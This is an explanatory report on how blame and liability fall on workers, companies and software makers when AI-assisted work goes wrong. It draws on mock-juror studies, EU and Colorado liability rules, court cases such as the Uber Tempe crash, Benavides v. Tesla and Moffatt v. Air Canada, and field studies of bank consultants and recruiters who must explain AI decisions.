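The first juror moved all of the AI's 15% to the company, so none of it leaked to the victim or the user. The second juror divided the 15% among all three in proportion to their existing shares. Whether this counts as leakage depends on what the company should be responsible for. If it is responsible for whatever its product does, the victim and the user are taking 8 percentage points of blame that belong to the company. If the AI is simply removed from the case, everyone's share should grow in proportion, and the second juror treated all three equally.

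The third juror's allocation counts as leakage by either standard, because the company's share fell from 40% to 30% even though removing the AI left more fault to distribute. If each defendant pays only for their own share of a $100,000 loss, this juror would award the author $75,000, with $30,000 from the company and $45,000 from the editor. The first juror would award $90,000, with $55,000 from the company and $35,000 from the editor.

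Nguyen and colleagues counted leakage in two ways among the allocations that had originally given the AI some fault. When they expected the company to absorb the AI's whole share, they found leakage in 71 of 97 allocations (73%). It went only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. When they allowed for proportional scaling, leakage remained in 26 of 95 allocations (27%), with 13 involving only the user, 10 only the victim, and 3 both. They left two allocations out of the second count because the jurors had originally given the AI all of the fault, which left no other shares to scale.

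The 27% and 73% therefore measure different things and are not the two ends of a margin of error. Both are shares of allocations with noticeable leakage, not measures of how much blame moved, so a juror who shifted 2 points and one who shifted 25 could count equally. The lower figure is better evidence of a tendency to spare the company, because jurors can be counted in the higher one just by scaling up everyone's share.

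In their final test, Nguyen and colleagues found that jurors rarely changed their findings to produce a particular payout. Some jurors learned of rules under which a small change in fault has a large effect on the payout, such as one that denies compensation to a victim who is even 1% at fault. In this group, 10 of 258 allocations of fault crossed a threshold that altered the payout, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who learned only of rules without such thresholds. The few jurors who crossed one and explained the change usually made a new argument about the facts without mentioning the money.

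This experiment is limited as evidence about employees because none of its four users works for someone who told them to use AI or decided how much of its output they had to check. The editor is doing a friend a favour, and the restaurant owner is looking after his own business. The company in the experiment is the AI's maker, so jurors had no employer to blame.

### Adding a company

People blame an individual less when a company clearly contributed to the failure. In a fourth study by Carro and Lagnado, the company that developed the money-making AI had skipped safety tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants blamed the AI about as much as before but blamed the innocent user less, even though this time the user had also left the AI unsupervised.

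Some of that relief may come from having more parties to judge. A fifth study did not include a company but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user behaved the same way as in the earlier study that described a single AI, but received an average blame of 28 instead of 50.

Earlier research also suggests that people expect a lot of companies. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines caused but expected developers to pay more. They also cite the legal scholar Valerie Hans, who found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. Neither finding concerns an employer whose own employee signed the work.

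In November 2026 the trade press reported a survey in which American workers blamed leaders and safety departments, not employees, when an AI-written safety document led to an injury. TRADESAFE, which sells lockout devices and other safety equipment, published its survey on 6 October, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (2026).

*Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reports a TRADESAFE survey of 514 workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. Each worker read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake. They were randomly told that a person had written it, that an AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or that an AI had drafted it and nobody had reviewed it. When the unreviewed draft led to a serious injury, 28% of workers blamed the company's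 leadership, 28% blamed the safety department, and 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document.

The headline finding is about a document that nobody reviewed, so it cannot show whether workers spare a reviewer from blame. Adding a review to the AI draft reduced the combined share blaming leadership or the safety department by 17 percentage points, to 39%. That share was 49% for the human-written procedure.

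If TRADESAFE divided the workers evenly among the three versions, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 10 points between any two versions. The 17-point difference exceeds that, but the 7-point difference between the unreviewed draft and the human-written procedure does not. Tilo gives the employee's share of the blame only for the unreviewed draft, so the 17 points could have gone to the reviewer, the AI or someone else. Even so, the result fits the worry that a nominal review protects the people who organised it. Workers blamed leaders less after a review, and nothing in Tilo's description of the scenario suggests that the workers knew how thorough the review was.

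The survey also found that people in the same industries disagree about how much review takes place. 74% of company leaders said that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents before use, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. A leader who believes that every document is properly checked will tend to blame the reviewer when an error gets through. Herbert Post, a vice president of TRADESAFE, wants each procedure to have "a named person who signs it off and answers for it", and he wants that person to know the task and the site.

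### How close the cases come to a nominal reviewer

Each of these designs has some features of a nominal reviewer's job, but all of them leave out the shortage of time.

| Study | The person's role | Main difference from a nominal reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Decides on loans together with an AI | Nobody knows who erred, and participants cannot blame the employer |
| Awad and colleagues | Supervises a machine that is driving | One car to watch instead of a queue of cases |
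| Bernstein and colleagues | Reads a scan with help from AI | A professional with real authority over the result |
| Carro and Lagnado, first study | Gives an AI a harmless task | Never sees the output before it causes harm |
| Carro and Lagnado, third study | Carries out an AI's order | The order is to commit an obvious crime |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Uses an AI privately or for his own business | No employer and no duty to review |
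| TRADESAFE | Reviews an AI-drafted safety procedure, in one version | No reported figure for blame on the reviewer |

The results conflict less than they appear to, because people look for whoever chose the harmful act. If the scenario says that the AI chose it, as in the bank hack, they blame the AI more than they blame an innocent user. If they cannot tell who made the mistake, they assume that the human had more freedom and shift responsibility towards the human. If participants are not given the option of blaming the AI, its share of the blame goes to others, and a company receives part of it only if it is one of the options. When both the person and the machine failed, the person's failure to step in can also look like a choice.

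On this reading, a nominal reviewer is likely to be blamed for a faulty draft that the AI wrote, because the reviewer's approval is on record and looks like a free decision. The perceived-autonomy explanation also suggests a defence. If people blame the reviewer because they assume the reviewer could have acted differently, they should become more lenient when they learn that the reviewer had 63 seconds for each draft. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest testing whether the effect reverses when participants learn that procedures constrain the human.

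That defence may only partly work, since Oexl and Grossman's participants punished even an intermediary who had no fair option. A direct test would give every participant the same faulty document with the same signature, vary whether the reviewer had six minutes or one, and let participants blame the employer. In an actual dispute, people may never learn how long the reviewer had, because the employer usually owns the records that would show it.

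## Who has been punished or made to pay when AI-assisted work went wrong?

In the best-documented cases, companies have paid most of the compensation, while criminal penalties, professional discipline and dismissal have fallen mainly on individuals. Injured people usually seek compensation from whoever has money or insurance. Prosecutors must prove guilt, which is easier against the person at the controls than against a large company. Professional discipline applies only to people with a licence, such as lawyers and doctors, and only employees can be dismissed.

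Many of the people punished so far could have caught the error but did not, so they are poor examples of accountability sinks. However, some of their employers had also weakened or skipped other checks.

### How vicarious liability works

An employer can be vicariously liable without having done anything wrong itself, but only if the employee was negligent in a way closely connected with the job. Lawton and colleagues point out that even when a hospital pays for a doctor's mistake, it does so because a court has found the doctor at fault.

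Suppose a hospital doctor approves an AI system's recommendation to start insulin, and the patient suffers £200,000 of harm. If the patient can show that the doctor fell below the standard of a competent doctor, the hospital pays the £200,000 and the doctor usually pays nothing, but the judgment records that the doctor was negligent. If a competent doctor might have made the same choice, the claim fails against both the doctor and the hospital.

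The patient could also sue the hospital for its own negligence, for example in how it trained staff to use the system. That claim needs no finding against the doctor, and it fits a nominal reviewer's situation better because it concerns how the hospital organised the work. But Lawton and colleagues say the claim against the clinician requires less evidence and much less proof of what caused the harm, so a patient's lawyer will tend to start there.

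This gives an employer conflicting incentives when it talks about an employee. If a hospital would have to pay for its doctor's mistake, it benefits in court from showing that the doctor acted reasonably. In a press statement, it may prefer to suggest that one doctor ignored the policy, but the patient's lawyers could then use that statement against it.

Employers who pay damages can sometimes recover the money from the employee at fault, but they rarely do. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords held that a lorry driver had to reimburse his employer for the damages his careless driving had cost it. The employer's insurer had brought the case, and British insurers later agreed not to pursue employees this way unless there was collusion or deliberate misconduct.

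Contractors are more exposed than employees. The *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) explains that many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors, so the hospital is not vicariously liable for them under the ordinary rule. The patient may still be able to claim from the hospital by showing that it presented the doctor as its own and that the patient reasonably relied on this. Otherwise, the doctor may be the only person the patient can sue for the decision.

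### Why a clinician is easier to sue than a software maker

Lawton and colleagues argue that a patient harmed by an AI recommendation will usually do better suing the clinician, whose employer would pay, than suing the company that made the software. To win a product liability claim, the patient has to identify a defect and prove that it caused the harm, which may take expensive experts if the AI system is opaque. In a negligence claim, the patient only has to show what a competent clinician would have done, a question courts decide all the time.

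The law of England and Wales adds further obstacles to claims against software companies. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not appear to treat software as a product unless it comes with hardware. It judges defects as of the time of supply, so a fault introduced by a later update may not count. It also gives makers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A clinician who loses a case can ask the software company to contribute to the damages, but must show that the company is also liable, and the company may have excluded such claims in its contract.

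American malpractice law can also leave the doctor responsible for the software's mistake. The *Research Handbook* describes a doctor who can treat migraines with either the standard drug or a newer one with more dangerous side effects. If the AI wrongly recommends the newer drug and the doctor prescribes it, the doctor will probably be liable for the injury. If the AI rightly recommends the newer drug but the doctor prescribes the standard one, the doctor will probably not be liable, even if the patient suffers. The safest way to avoid liability is to follow the AI only when it agrees with standard practice. A nominal reviewer can't reliably do that, because it requires noticing when the AI departs from standard practice.

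The standard of care takes some account of the resources available to the doctor. A doctor with too many recommendations to check could argue that a competent colleague would have done no better, but nobody knows how well that argument would work. When the *Research Handbook* came out in 2024, no court had directly decided a case about liability for AI in healthcare, so the claim that clinicians are easier targets was a prediction from general legal principles.

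### What the new European and Colorado rules change

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), removes several of the obstacles that Lawton and colleagues describe. It treats software as a product, whether or not it comes with hardware. Makers remain liable for defects caused by updates under their control, or by the lack of a safety update. Once an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, the person need only show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the maker proves otherwise.

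The directive also stops a maker from reducing what it owes an injured person by blaming someone else who contributed to the harm. Suppose a patient loses €200,000 because of a defective recommendation that a doctor carelessly approved. The patient can claim the full €200,000 from the maker, even if a court thinks the doctor was half to blame. National law may then let the maker recover part of the money from the hospital, so the doctor's conduct could still be at issue in a second dispute.

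Under the directive, makers cannot use a contract to limit their liability to the injured person, but instructions to check the output may still help them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its presentation, instructions and foreseeable uses. A maker could argue that it sold advice for a doctor to check, not a finished decision. The patient could reply that hurried approval is a foreseeable use. The directive does not settle which argument is right.

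Many errors at work fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. Someone who loses money because of a wrongly refused loan cannot claim under it, nor can a client whose lawyer cites an invented case. It applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and it does not bind the United Kingdom, which Lawton and colleagues were writing about.

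EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Another twelve had drafts, seven were at an earlier stage, and five had made no known progress.

The directive makes it easier for injured patients in the EU to sue the software company, but it leaves existing claims against clinicians in place. This weakens the argument that the clinician is the easier target. A patient who can prove ordinary negligence may still choose to sue the clinician, particularly if suing the company would mean being the first to test a new law.

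Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a law on automated decisions on 14 May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). It replaces the state's broader 2024 AI law and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, courts must divide fault between an AI system's developer and its deployer, the organisation that uses it, according to how far each was at fault. This rule applies only to claims under the state's discrimination laws.

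If a court awards a rejected job applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 40% and the employer 60% at fault, the developer owes $40,000 and the employer owes $60,000. The developer is liable only if the employer used the system in a way that the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. A contract that made the employer cover the developer's share would be void. This protects employers, but the rule does not mention the employees who approve individual decisions. It also does not help a doctor or an engineer who approves an output that is wrong but not discriminatory.

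### The Uber crash in Tempe

The clearest example of a worker receiving a criminal sentence while the company was not charged comes from a self-driving car test. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the backup driver, whose job was to take over if the system failed.

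The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the Uber test driver's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, Uber contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its drivers ineffectively and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three failures to Uber's poor safety culture.

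According to the NTSB's full report, Vasquez had a clear view of Herzberg, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a television programme. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. Her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone.

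Uber had also removed the second employee who, until the autumn of 2017, rode in each test car to monitor the system and log unusual events. It gave that work to the driver so that it could run more cars. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers using their phones and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the recordings of Vasquez before the crash.

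The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept reclassifying her, and each time it treated her as a new object with no previous path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent, but Uber had designed it to then delay hard braking for one second, partly to avoid false alarms and partly to let the driver take over. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because of possible radar interference. Tests suggest that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or slowed the car. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run together.

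Because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk decided whether to charge the company. In her letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons, and she recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Uber had by then settled with Herzberg's family, according to Meyer (2019).

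Vasquez's case is only partly an accountability sink, because she could see the road, had enough time to act, and would not have been penalised for taking control, which was her job. But Uber relied on one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, which people do badly, and rarely checked whether she was doing it. Her defence lawyer told the court that a crash was only a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Only Vasquez was criminally prosecuted, although the evidence supports both descriptions.

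### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida civil jury put most of the fault for a fatal crash on the driver but still ordered Tesla to pay a large sum. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

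In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla had argued throughout that Autopilot was never meant to replace a driver's attention, but the jury decided that the way Tesla designed and introduced the system had helped make drivers inattentive, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

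Payment can be divided very differently from fault. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's side and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The total of $42.6 million reflects Tesla's 33% share of the fault, which implies total losses of about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of covering a loss, bringing Tesla's bill to about $243 million. McGee's 67% would be roughly $86 million, but he had already settled with the plaintiffs.

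Tesla owes only its own share of the compensation. Some American states instead apply joint and several liability, which lets an injured person collect the full compensation from any defendant who is partly at fault. That rule would have let the plaintiffs seek the full $129 million from Tesla, before any deduction for McGee's settlement. Nguyen and colleagues found that mock jurors often moved an AI's share of the blame to its user or victim. They suggest applying joint and several liability only to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This would help victims when jurors assign too little fault to a company, but it would also make a careless user liable for the whole loss.

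Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The appeal was still pending that July, according to a brief filed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that wants the court to vacate the verdict. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That reduction would leave punitive damages of about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensation.

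McGee was a customer, not an employee, and he was not an accountability sink, because he had real control over the car and could have kept his eyes on the road. Some drivers have much less chance to act. Lawton and colleagues note that in many Tesla collisions, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact. They expect that a country with a fault-based system, such as the UK, would probably still hold the driver liable.

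### Air Canada's chatbot

When no employee approves an AI system's output, the company has no employee to blame if a customer is misinformed. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. But the airline did not give the discount after travel, and it refused Moffatt's claim.

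In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, over what its chatbot had said. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

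The tribunal found that Air Canada itself had been careless, so it did not need to rely on vicarious liability. Moffatt would probably have got the same result if a call-centre worker had approved the chatbot's reply after a ten-second look, but Air Canada could then have told the public that an employee had failed to follow the fare policy. The decision is from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts.

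### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers who filed documents citing cases that a chatbot invented are the largest group of people sanctioned for AI errors. Researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025 and was growing by several a day, so the total is now much higher. Many of these cases involve people who represented themselves and so had no employer or client to answer to.

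In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing vouches that they have made reasonable inquiries. The rules normally hold a law firm jointly responsible when one of its lawyers breaks this duty. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing, without checking the cases it cited. Several of them did not exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly.

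Later courts have divided responsibility in different ways. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer used his firm's AI tool to draft a motion in which eight of the nine cited cases did not exist. The judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined two other lawyers $1,000 each because their signatures were on a motion they had not checked. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one firm sent an AI-generated outline to colleagues at another, and nobody at either firm checked it. A court-appointed official ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000 but did not penalise any individual lawyers.

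In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco sanctioned three lawyers but not their firm, Butler Snow, which had warned its lawyers about AI and had a policy on its use. One of the three, a partner, had added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them. Manasco reprimanded all three, including the leader of their practice group, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar. She reasoned that fines and embarrassment had plainly not been enough to stop such filings.

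Nearly all of these lawyers could have used a legal database to check within minutes whether the cases existed, and lawyers can refuse to sign a filing. They are mostly professionals who neglected an ordinary duty. A junior lawyer with an impossible workload might be closer to an accountability sink, but court orders seldom record how much other work a lawyer had at the time. The Butler Snow decision also gives firms a reason to write an AI policy, which costs them less than giving lawyers time to follow it.

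### Dismissals and public blame

Employers can dismiss someone without proving anything in court, and outsiders usually hear only what the employer or employee chooses to publish. Several well-known examples come from journalism because errors there are published under someone's name.

In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article that attributed quotations made up by an AI tool to a real software developer. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, called this a serious failure of the site's standards, which do not allow unlabelled AI-generated material. The reporter responsible said that he had made the mistake while working with a fever and that his co-author had played no part in it. Futurism reported in March that Ars Technica had dismissed him. The reporter could have checked the quotations against the developer's public blog, although illness made a mistake more likely.

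A reporter at the Cody Enterprise, a Wyoming newspaper, resigned in August 2024 after a competitor noticed invented quotations in his articles, including some attributed to the state's governor. His editor, Chris Bacon, apologised for missing them and stayed in his post. Bacon said of catching the quotations, "It was my job", and described the reporter as a hurried beginner who had trusted AI.

As with Marco Buscaglia's summer reading list, both writers could have checked the material and editors also let it through, but each time it was the writer who lost work.

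In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund the last instalment of a government contract worth A$440,000 after an academic found invented references in its report on the welfare system. The revised version disclosed the use of a generative AI tool. Deloitte said it had resolved the matter with its client and did not publicly blame a named employee. The report carried the firm's name, so the firm was the natural target for blame. It is not publicly known whether Deloitte disciplined anyone.

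Software companies seldom have to name anyone either. When AI-assisted code breaks something, customers see an outage, and the company decides how to explain it. Amazon, for instance, attributed two outages to user error, blaming its staff without identifying them. A programmer dismissed for approving faulty AI code would often have good reason to keep quiet while looking for another job.

### Who had authority and who was sanctioned

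| Case | Who had authority | Who was sanctioned | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash | The backup driver, over the car; Uber, over staffing, monitoring and braking | The driver and Uber | Probation for the driver; Uber settled with the family but faced no criminal charge |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | The driver, over the car; Tesla, over design and marketing | Both | The driver settled; $243 million verdict against Tesla, under appeal in July 2026 |
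| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Air Canada | Air Canada | About C$812 |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Both lawyers | Both lawyers and their firm | $5,000 joint fine |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* | Three lawyers | All three | Fines; one removed from the case |
| *Lacey v. State Farm* | Lawyers at two firms | The two firms | About $31,000 |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* | Three lawyers | All three, but not the firm | Reprimand, removal from the case and referral to the bar |
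| Ars Technica | The reporter; editors, over publication | The reporter | Dismissal |
| Cody Enterprise | The reporter and his editor | The reporter | Resignation |
| Deloitte Australia | Deloitte | Deloitte | Partial refund |
| Summer reading list | The freelancer, over the titles; the syndicator and newspapers, over checking | The freelancer | Loss of the client, public blame |

None of these people clearly fits the definition of an accountability sink, because each had some real chance to prevent the error. Such employees may still be common, because an error becomes a public case only if someone notices it, traces it to an AI system, and sues or tells a journalist. Cases involving lawyers are easy to find because opponents have good reason to check their citations and judges publish their orders. An insurance clerk who approves 400 decisions a day has no opponent checking each one, and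 if the employer dismisses the clerk after a complaint, there may be no public record.

Settlements hide other cases, along with evidence about how much time reviewers had to check the work. Prosecutors and reporters may also prefer cases with an obvious personal failing, such as a driver watching television, over those where a conscientious reviewer missed a plausible mistake. This would make employers look less at fault in the public record than they are. The bias could also run the other way, since journalists also like stories about innocent workers who take the blame for a machine.

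Measuring how often employees take the blame for AI-generated work would require knowing how many people approve AI output, how many of them lack the means to check it, and how often they are punished when an error gets through. A count of court orders provides none of these figures, and even a complete list of punished employees would not be enough without them.

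## How do workers behave when they must answer for an AI's decisions?

The best evidence about workers who answer for an AI's decisions comes from researchers who have interviewed them or watched them at work, because most of these workers never appear in court orders or news stories. Burmeister, Kettemann and Schulz (2025), who studied human involvement in automated lending, noted that little was known about the real conditions of such work. In the few direct studies, some workers invented reasons for decisions they did not understand, and some falsified data to get round the system. Others liked the system and gained status from it.

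### Assistant, arbiter and manager

For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 American workers who had each used an AI system for at least three months. Six were doctors, five worked in banks, and five had jobs in which AI allocated or directed their work, such as crew member at a large chain. Each worker demonstrated the system during a 90-minute interview. The researchers then compared who made the decisions, who could challenge them, who had to explain them and who bore the consequences. They found that AI played three roles.

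When AI acts as an assistant, it advises a worker who makes the decision. All six doctors used AI this way. They had both authority and accountability, and mostly wanted help checking the output, such as a warning that a scan's quality might make the result unreliable.

When AI acts as an arbiter, it makes the decision and a worker tells the customer. The bank employees used systems that approved or refused loans. Lee and colleagues call such a worker the explainer-of-record, because the worker has to explain and defend the AI's decision. One banker said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar circumstances. The system approved one and refused the other, and all he could do was apologise.

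When AI acts as a manager, it directs the work or makes recommendations that staff are expected to follow. Staff have to explain themselves only when they depart from it. A recruiting director said that anyone who disagreed with the system had to justify the disagreement to the team. At one chain, someone visited to check that the crew were following the AI's schedule. One crew member said they obeyed for a while after each visit and then went back to doing things their own way.

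The gap between accountability and authority was clearest in the arbiter role. Two bank branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical insurance problem or a natural disaster. The managers thought the system had ignored these circumstances. They had to explain the refusals but had few ways to record an exception or change the result.

An explainer-of-record is not necessarily an accountability sink. Customers may be angry with a loan officer, but Lee and colleagues report no case of an employer disciplining one for the system's mistakes. A loan officer is more like Davies's airline gate attendant, except that customers expect the loan officer to understand the decision.

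The researchers acknowledge that each role in their study came mainly from one industry, so they cannot tell whether the bankers' difficulties came from their role or their industry. All the workers were in the United States, and the researchers did not interview customers, system designers or the executives who chose the systems. They cite a 2026 study by Furkan Özdemir and colleagues that found a similar gap among frontline supervisors, who answered for results they could neither fully understand nor contest.

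### False reasons at a German bank

*'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) compared three companies where experts had to present AI decisions they could not easily overrule.

| | Bank | Plant-breeding company | Consumer goods company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who explained the decisions | Loan consultants | Seed sorters | Recruiters |
| People they had to convince | Loan customers | Supply chain managers | Senior managers |
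| How often they dealt with the same people | Usually once | Continually | Continually |
| Period of fieldwork | 2019–2025 | 2021–2023 | 2018–2022 |
| Time spent observing | About 31 days | About 170 days | About 180 days |

At a large German bank, consultants used to decide on loans themselves. They could approve a borderline customer at a higher interest rate, and could usually explain a refusal by pointing to something concrete, such as existing debts. In 2017 the bank handed these decisions to an AI system. Consultants now entered the customer's details and clicked "make a decision". If the system refused the loan, it produced a page of bullet points giving the reasons.

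The reasons often made no sense to the consultants. One described a customer with an above-average income and no debts, whom the system had refused because of an "unstable financial situation". Consultants commonly kept the screen turned away from the customer and gave reasons they knew from their earlier work, such as a bad credit history or an income threshold that had risen with inflation. "How should the customer know?" one consultant asked the researchers. They could have shown the customer the page or admitted that they did not understand it.

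The consultants hid the AI's role from customers, which Mayer and colleagues call masking. They feared that customers who discovered how little consultants now decided would apply online instead, and that the consultants would eventually lose their jobs. Hiding the AI may also have protected the bank from blame, but that was not their reason for doing it.

The researchers watched one consultant attribute a refusal to the customer's credit history. When the customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted that there must be an entry he did not know about, and the puzzled customer let the matter drop. It is unclear whether the system had given credit history as the reason or the consultant had made it up.

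Customers rarely challenged these explanations because they assumed the consultant knew best. They seldom applied for another loan soon afterwards, so consultants heard little criticism and had no obvious reason to change. The consultants were still masking the system when the fieldwork ended in 2025. The same researchers report in Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) that several customers had noticed the consultants' confusion and that an unspecified number moved to a competitor.

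A false reason can also lead a customer to try to fix the wrong problem. Someone who believes they were refused because of their credit history might spend months looking for an entry that does not exist. The researchers did not follow refused customers to see whether this happened.

### Falsifying the data

Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, describe what appears to be the same bank under a pseudonym. It had the same number of employees, about 135,000, and launched its system in the same year. The researchers interviewed 39 loan consultants, 14 of the bank's managers and 11 people at the company that supplied the system. Consultants could not overrule the system's decisions or enter information outside its fixed fields.

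Some experienced consultants changed the information they entered. For example, the system rejected customers who had only recently moved to Germany, but it did not verify how long they had lived there. One consultant said that changing one year to two could turn a refusal into an approval. Another said they did this when a customer seemed nice, and perhaps also to regain some of their old power.

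The supplier noticed and introduced software to detect suspicious changes. Its former chief executive said the supplier tolerated some manipulation but responded when it found a cluster of cases in one branch. A consultant who thought the system had judged a customer wrongly therefore had no proper way to say so, and the supplier saw the disagreement only as possible misconduct.

False entries could also have skewed the system's lending criteria, which it adjusted according to how customers repaid. If consultants recorded new arrivals as long-term residents, the system would learn less about how reliably new arrivals repay. Strich and colleagues do not report that this happened.

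The consultants were not necessarily better judges than the system. Before 2017, they approved many loans that customers failed to repay, and the bank blamed inconsistent and subjective decisions. After the system took over, the default rate fell and customers got an answer within minutes instead of weeks.

### Workers who gained standing

Other consultants at the bank welcomed the system because it had made their new jobs possible. Loan consulting had previously required special training and experience, but the bank could now move employees into it from the front desk and reception. These new consultants saw themselves as promoted, while many of the experienced consultants, who had the same job description, felt reduced to entering data.

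The newer consultants also handled refusals differently, showing the customer the system's decision and saying it was final. One found this "much nicer" because it avoided a long discussion. These consultants were open about the system's role, but they used it as an accountability sink in Davies's sense.

The workers sometimes could not explain a refusal convincingly, which weakened their position. At first, many did not ask about decisions they did not understand, for fear of looking incompetent. They asked more once the supplier offered live chat and video calls, which let them get help without their colleagues knowing.

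The recruiters at the consumer goods company also embraced their system. Senior managers had often dismissed the recruiters' chosen candidates, partly because they thought they knew better what the job required. In 2018 the company took away the recruiters' access to CVs and motivation letters and introduced an AI tool that selected candidates for interview by their personality traits. The recruiters began presenting the tool's scores and word clouds as objective evidence, although one admitted to having "no clue" why the tool had chosen particular traits.

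This impressed the managers at first, but they soon began asking what the numbers meant. One wanted to know whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad. The recruiter said it was low but gave nothing to compare it with. In late 2019 the recruiters started a four-month project with the developers to redesign the output. The new reports compared each candidate with high- and low-performing employees and suggested interview questions. Managers used them, and the recruiters found it easier to win arguments about candidates.

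The recruiters gained standing because managers accepted the tool's choices, but this does not show that the company hired better people. Mayer and colleagues also suspect that the gain may not last. The recruiters presented the choices as the tool's alone, which hid their contribution and may eventually make them look unnecessary. The fieldwork ended before the researchers could see whether this happened.

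### Learning to give a real explanation

The seed sorters at the plant-breeding company started out much like the loan consultants. They had judged seeds by sight and touch until the company introduced machines that used X-rays and other imaging. The machines evaluated and sorted the seeds in one step, so the sorters could not overrule them. When supply chain managers asked why a batch had done badly, the sorters mentioned colour or size, "even if that was not the reason from the model", as one put it.

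These managers were harder to satisfy than bank customers because they had to decide which country each batch should go to and needed to know more than "colour". One complained about this in a team meeting. The sorters began studying the machines' images and running small projects to compare the images with how the seeds grew. They learned to point out features suggesting, for example, that some seeds would come up late. Eventually sorters and managers met every week, and managers who had doubts about a batch asked the sorters for advice.

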